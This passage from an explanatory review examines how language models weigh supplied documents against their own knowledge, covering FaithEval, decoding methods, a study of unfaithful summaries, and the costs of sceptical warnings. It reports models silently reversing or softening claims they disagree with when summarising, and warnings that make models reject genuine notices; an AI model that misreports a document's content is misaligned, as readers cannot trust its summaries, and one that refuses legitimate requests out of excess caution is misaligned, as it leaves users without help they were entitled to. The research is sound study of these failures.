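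Ye and colleagues also describe earlier methods that give a separate answer from each source and let the user choose. This shows disagreements but leaves the user to settle them. It can also make a bad source look respectable, as when chatbots presented the Pravda network as one side of "conflicting reports". If only one page makes a claim, there is no conflict to show, so the system has to show what kind of page it is.

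### When departing from the document is the error

For some tasks, the model should follow the document even if it is wrong. FaithEval includes about 1,000 school science questions with passages that fabricate evidence for a false answer. One passage claims that a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model to use only the supplied information, so Ming and colleagues count the passage's answer as correct. GPT-4o got 96% of the questions right without a passage, but when given one, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. In a study of misinformation, not giving the passage's answer would count as resistance.

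The prompt justifies the scoring, and a lawyer who asks what a contract says wouldn't want the model to correct it. But training a model to score well on such a benchmark may also make it repeat more false pages.

Much research on decoding, the step in which a model turns its scores into a choice of token, has the same aim. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, build on an older method that runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

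*new score = (1+α) × score with document − α × score without it*

Suppose the model gives 1889 a score of 6 without the travel blog and 5 with it, and gives 1899 a score of 1 without the blog and 4 with it. Even with the blog, the model would answer 1889. With α set to 1, the new scores are 4 for 1889 and 7 for 1899, so the method makes the model repeat the blog's error. A negative α would weaken the blog's influence instead, and an α of −1 would remove it.

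The older method raised Llama 3 8B's score on passages with swapped names from 47% to 56%, counting the swapped name as correct, but cut its accuracy on ordinary trivia questions from 89% to 56%. The newer method avoids most of that loss in accuracy by first predicting whether the passage conflicts with the model's own knowledge. It scored 65% on the swapped names and 88% on the trivia questions. Making the model follow its documents more closely is useful if they are more up to date than the model, but harmful if they are false.

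#### Models that alter what they summarise

Models can also depart from a document without being asked to check it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of reports on large studies. The documents in each pair were the same except that one made a claim the models agreed with and the other made a conflicting claim. They asked 22 versions of models from eight families for summaries, and a separate model judged whether each summary was faithful. A summary that added a separate disclaimer could still pass if it reported the claim unchanged.

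Their main measure is the difference between the two rates:

*faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of agreeable claims − faithful summaries of conflicting claims*

Models summarised claims more faithfully when they agreed with them, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 99% of its summaries faithful when it agreed with the claim and 66.7% when it didn't. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 7 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and 26 in the 70-billion-parameter version. When the researchers told Claude to reason before summarising, only 10.3% of its summaries of claims it disagreed with were faithful, often because it described the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

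Some of these failures were visible. On documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar subjects, Claude openly refused in 46.6% of cases and reversed the claim without notice in only 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open-weight model, reversed the claim without notice in 6.2% of cases before the training stage that rewards preferred answers, and in 46.9% after it. A reader can see a refusal and check the original, but has no reason to suspect a reversed summary.

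The results were milder with 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Seven models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of their summaries, but mainly because they softened the claims. The models reversed a claim without saying so in only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those with reasoning. The scoring counts changing "confirmed" to "claims" as a failure, though many editors would consider that change good practice.

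Zahraei and colleagues mainly blame the later stages of training. In one model family, the stage that rewards preferred answers increased the gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points. When they repeated that stage in another model with faithful summaries as the preferred answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7. Removing safety examples from training only reduced the gap from 21.8 to 20.2 overall, though it helped more on sensitive subjects.

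These findings seem to contradict the experiments in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated nearly every false sentence it received. The difference may be partly because many of those sentences were about obscure facts, such as who directed a little-known film. Zahraei and colleagues found almost no gap on subjects where the models had no firm belief. The same model can therefore be too trusting about an obscure fact and too ready to rewrite a claim it recognises as false or harmful.

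### How common do bad documents have to be?

More distrust reduces total errors only if bad documents are common enough. Suppose one model accepts every document, while another rejects 80% of bad documents and 10% of good ones. Accepting a bad document and rejecting a good one each count as one error.

Among 1,000 documents of which 50 are bad, the credulous model makes 50 errors. The sceptical model accepts 10 bad documents and rejects 95 good ones, for 105 errors. If 200 are bad, the credulous model makes 200 errors and the sceptical one 40 + 80 = 120. The two do equally well when the errors that scepticism prevents match the ones it adds. With *b* as the extra share of bad documents that the sceptical model rejects and *g* as the extra share of good ones, this happens at

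*break-even share = g / (g + b) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) = 11%*

The sceptical model is better when more than 11% of the documents are bad.

Kanaan and colleagues tested a warning on both false and genuine notices, which gives real figures for this calculation. The table shows the percentage of each kind that each of three models acted on, and the resulting break-even share.

| Model | False, no warning | False, warning | Genuine, no warning | Genuine, warning | Break-even share |
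|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 52 | 99 | 92 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 53 | 96 | 78 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 7 | 89 | 48 | 65 |

Gemini was already the safest of the three models without the warning. The warning made it safer still, but nearly halved the share of genuine notices it handled. The warning reduces Gemini's total errors only if at least about two-thirds of the notices are false, which would be an unusually high share for an inbox.

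Counting all errors equally is often wrong, because paying a fraudster usually does more harm than asking the user about a real bill. If accepting a bad document is *k* times as bad as rejecting a good one, the break-even share becomes *g / (g + k × b)*. With *k* at 10, Gemini's falls from 65% to 16%. For a question about an old film, needlessly refusing to answer may be nearly as bad as giving the wrong name, so a warning that helps with payments could do more harm than good on trivia.

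Ye and colleagues derive a more general formula for systems that detect conflicts and conclude that missing a conflict is the main danger. Their conclusion assumes that false alarms are rare and that wrong warnings do little harm. Gemini's results show that the harm from wrong warnings can be large.

More distrust isn't always so harmful. Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning about unreliable information recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when three agents voted, with no significant loss when the information was true. Their questions covered common sense, morality and general knowledge, so the models could often answer without the passage. But an assistant that distrusts a genuine notice about a changed deadline has no other way to learn the new date. Distrust is therefore likely to do the most harm when the document is the only source, which is also when believing a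 false document is most dangerous.

### Reporting a claim with its source

A model can often attribute a claim to its source without accepting or rejecting it. For example, "An anonymous travel blog says the tower opened in 1899, but the operator gives 1889" reports the blog correctly and doesn't mislead anyone about the date. Even when the blog is the only source, attribution gives the information to a user who trusts the blog, without the model vouching for it.

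Zahraei and colleagues count a faithful report with a separate disclaimer as a success. But developers can accidentally forbid such disclaimers. When the researchers told models to be faithful and add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own, Gemma 3 12B stopped adding disclaimers, and its faithfulness on sensitive social topics fell by 26 points.

Attribution also fails if the model misjudges the source. "According to a leading research institute" makes a false claim more persuasive if the institute is invented, and Meta AI gave a Russian fabrication the authority of Le Point. The model has to state any doubt next to the claim, because many readers won't reach a caveat further down.

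Some tasks leave no room for attribution. A spreadsheet cell may accept only a number, and the next program to read it won't get the number's source. An assistant that receives an email with new bank details can't qualify a payment by citing the email. It has to send the money, refuse, or stop and ask the user.
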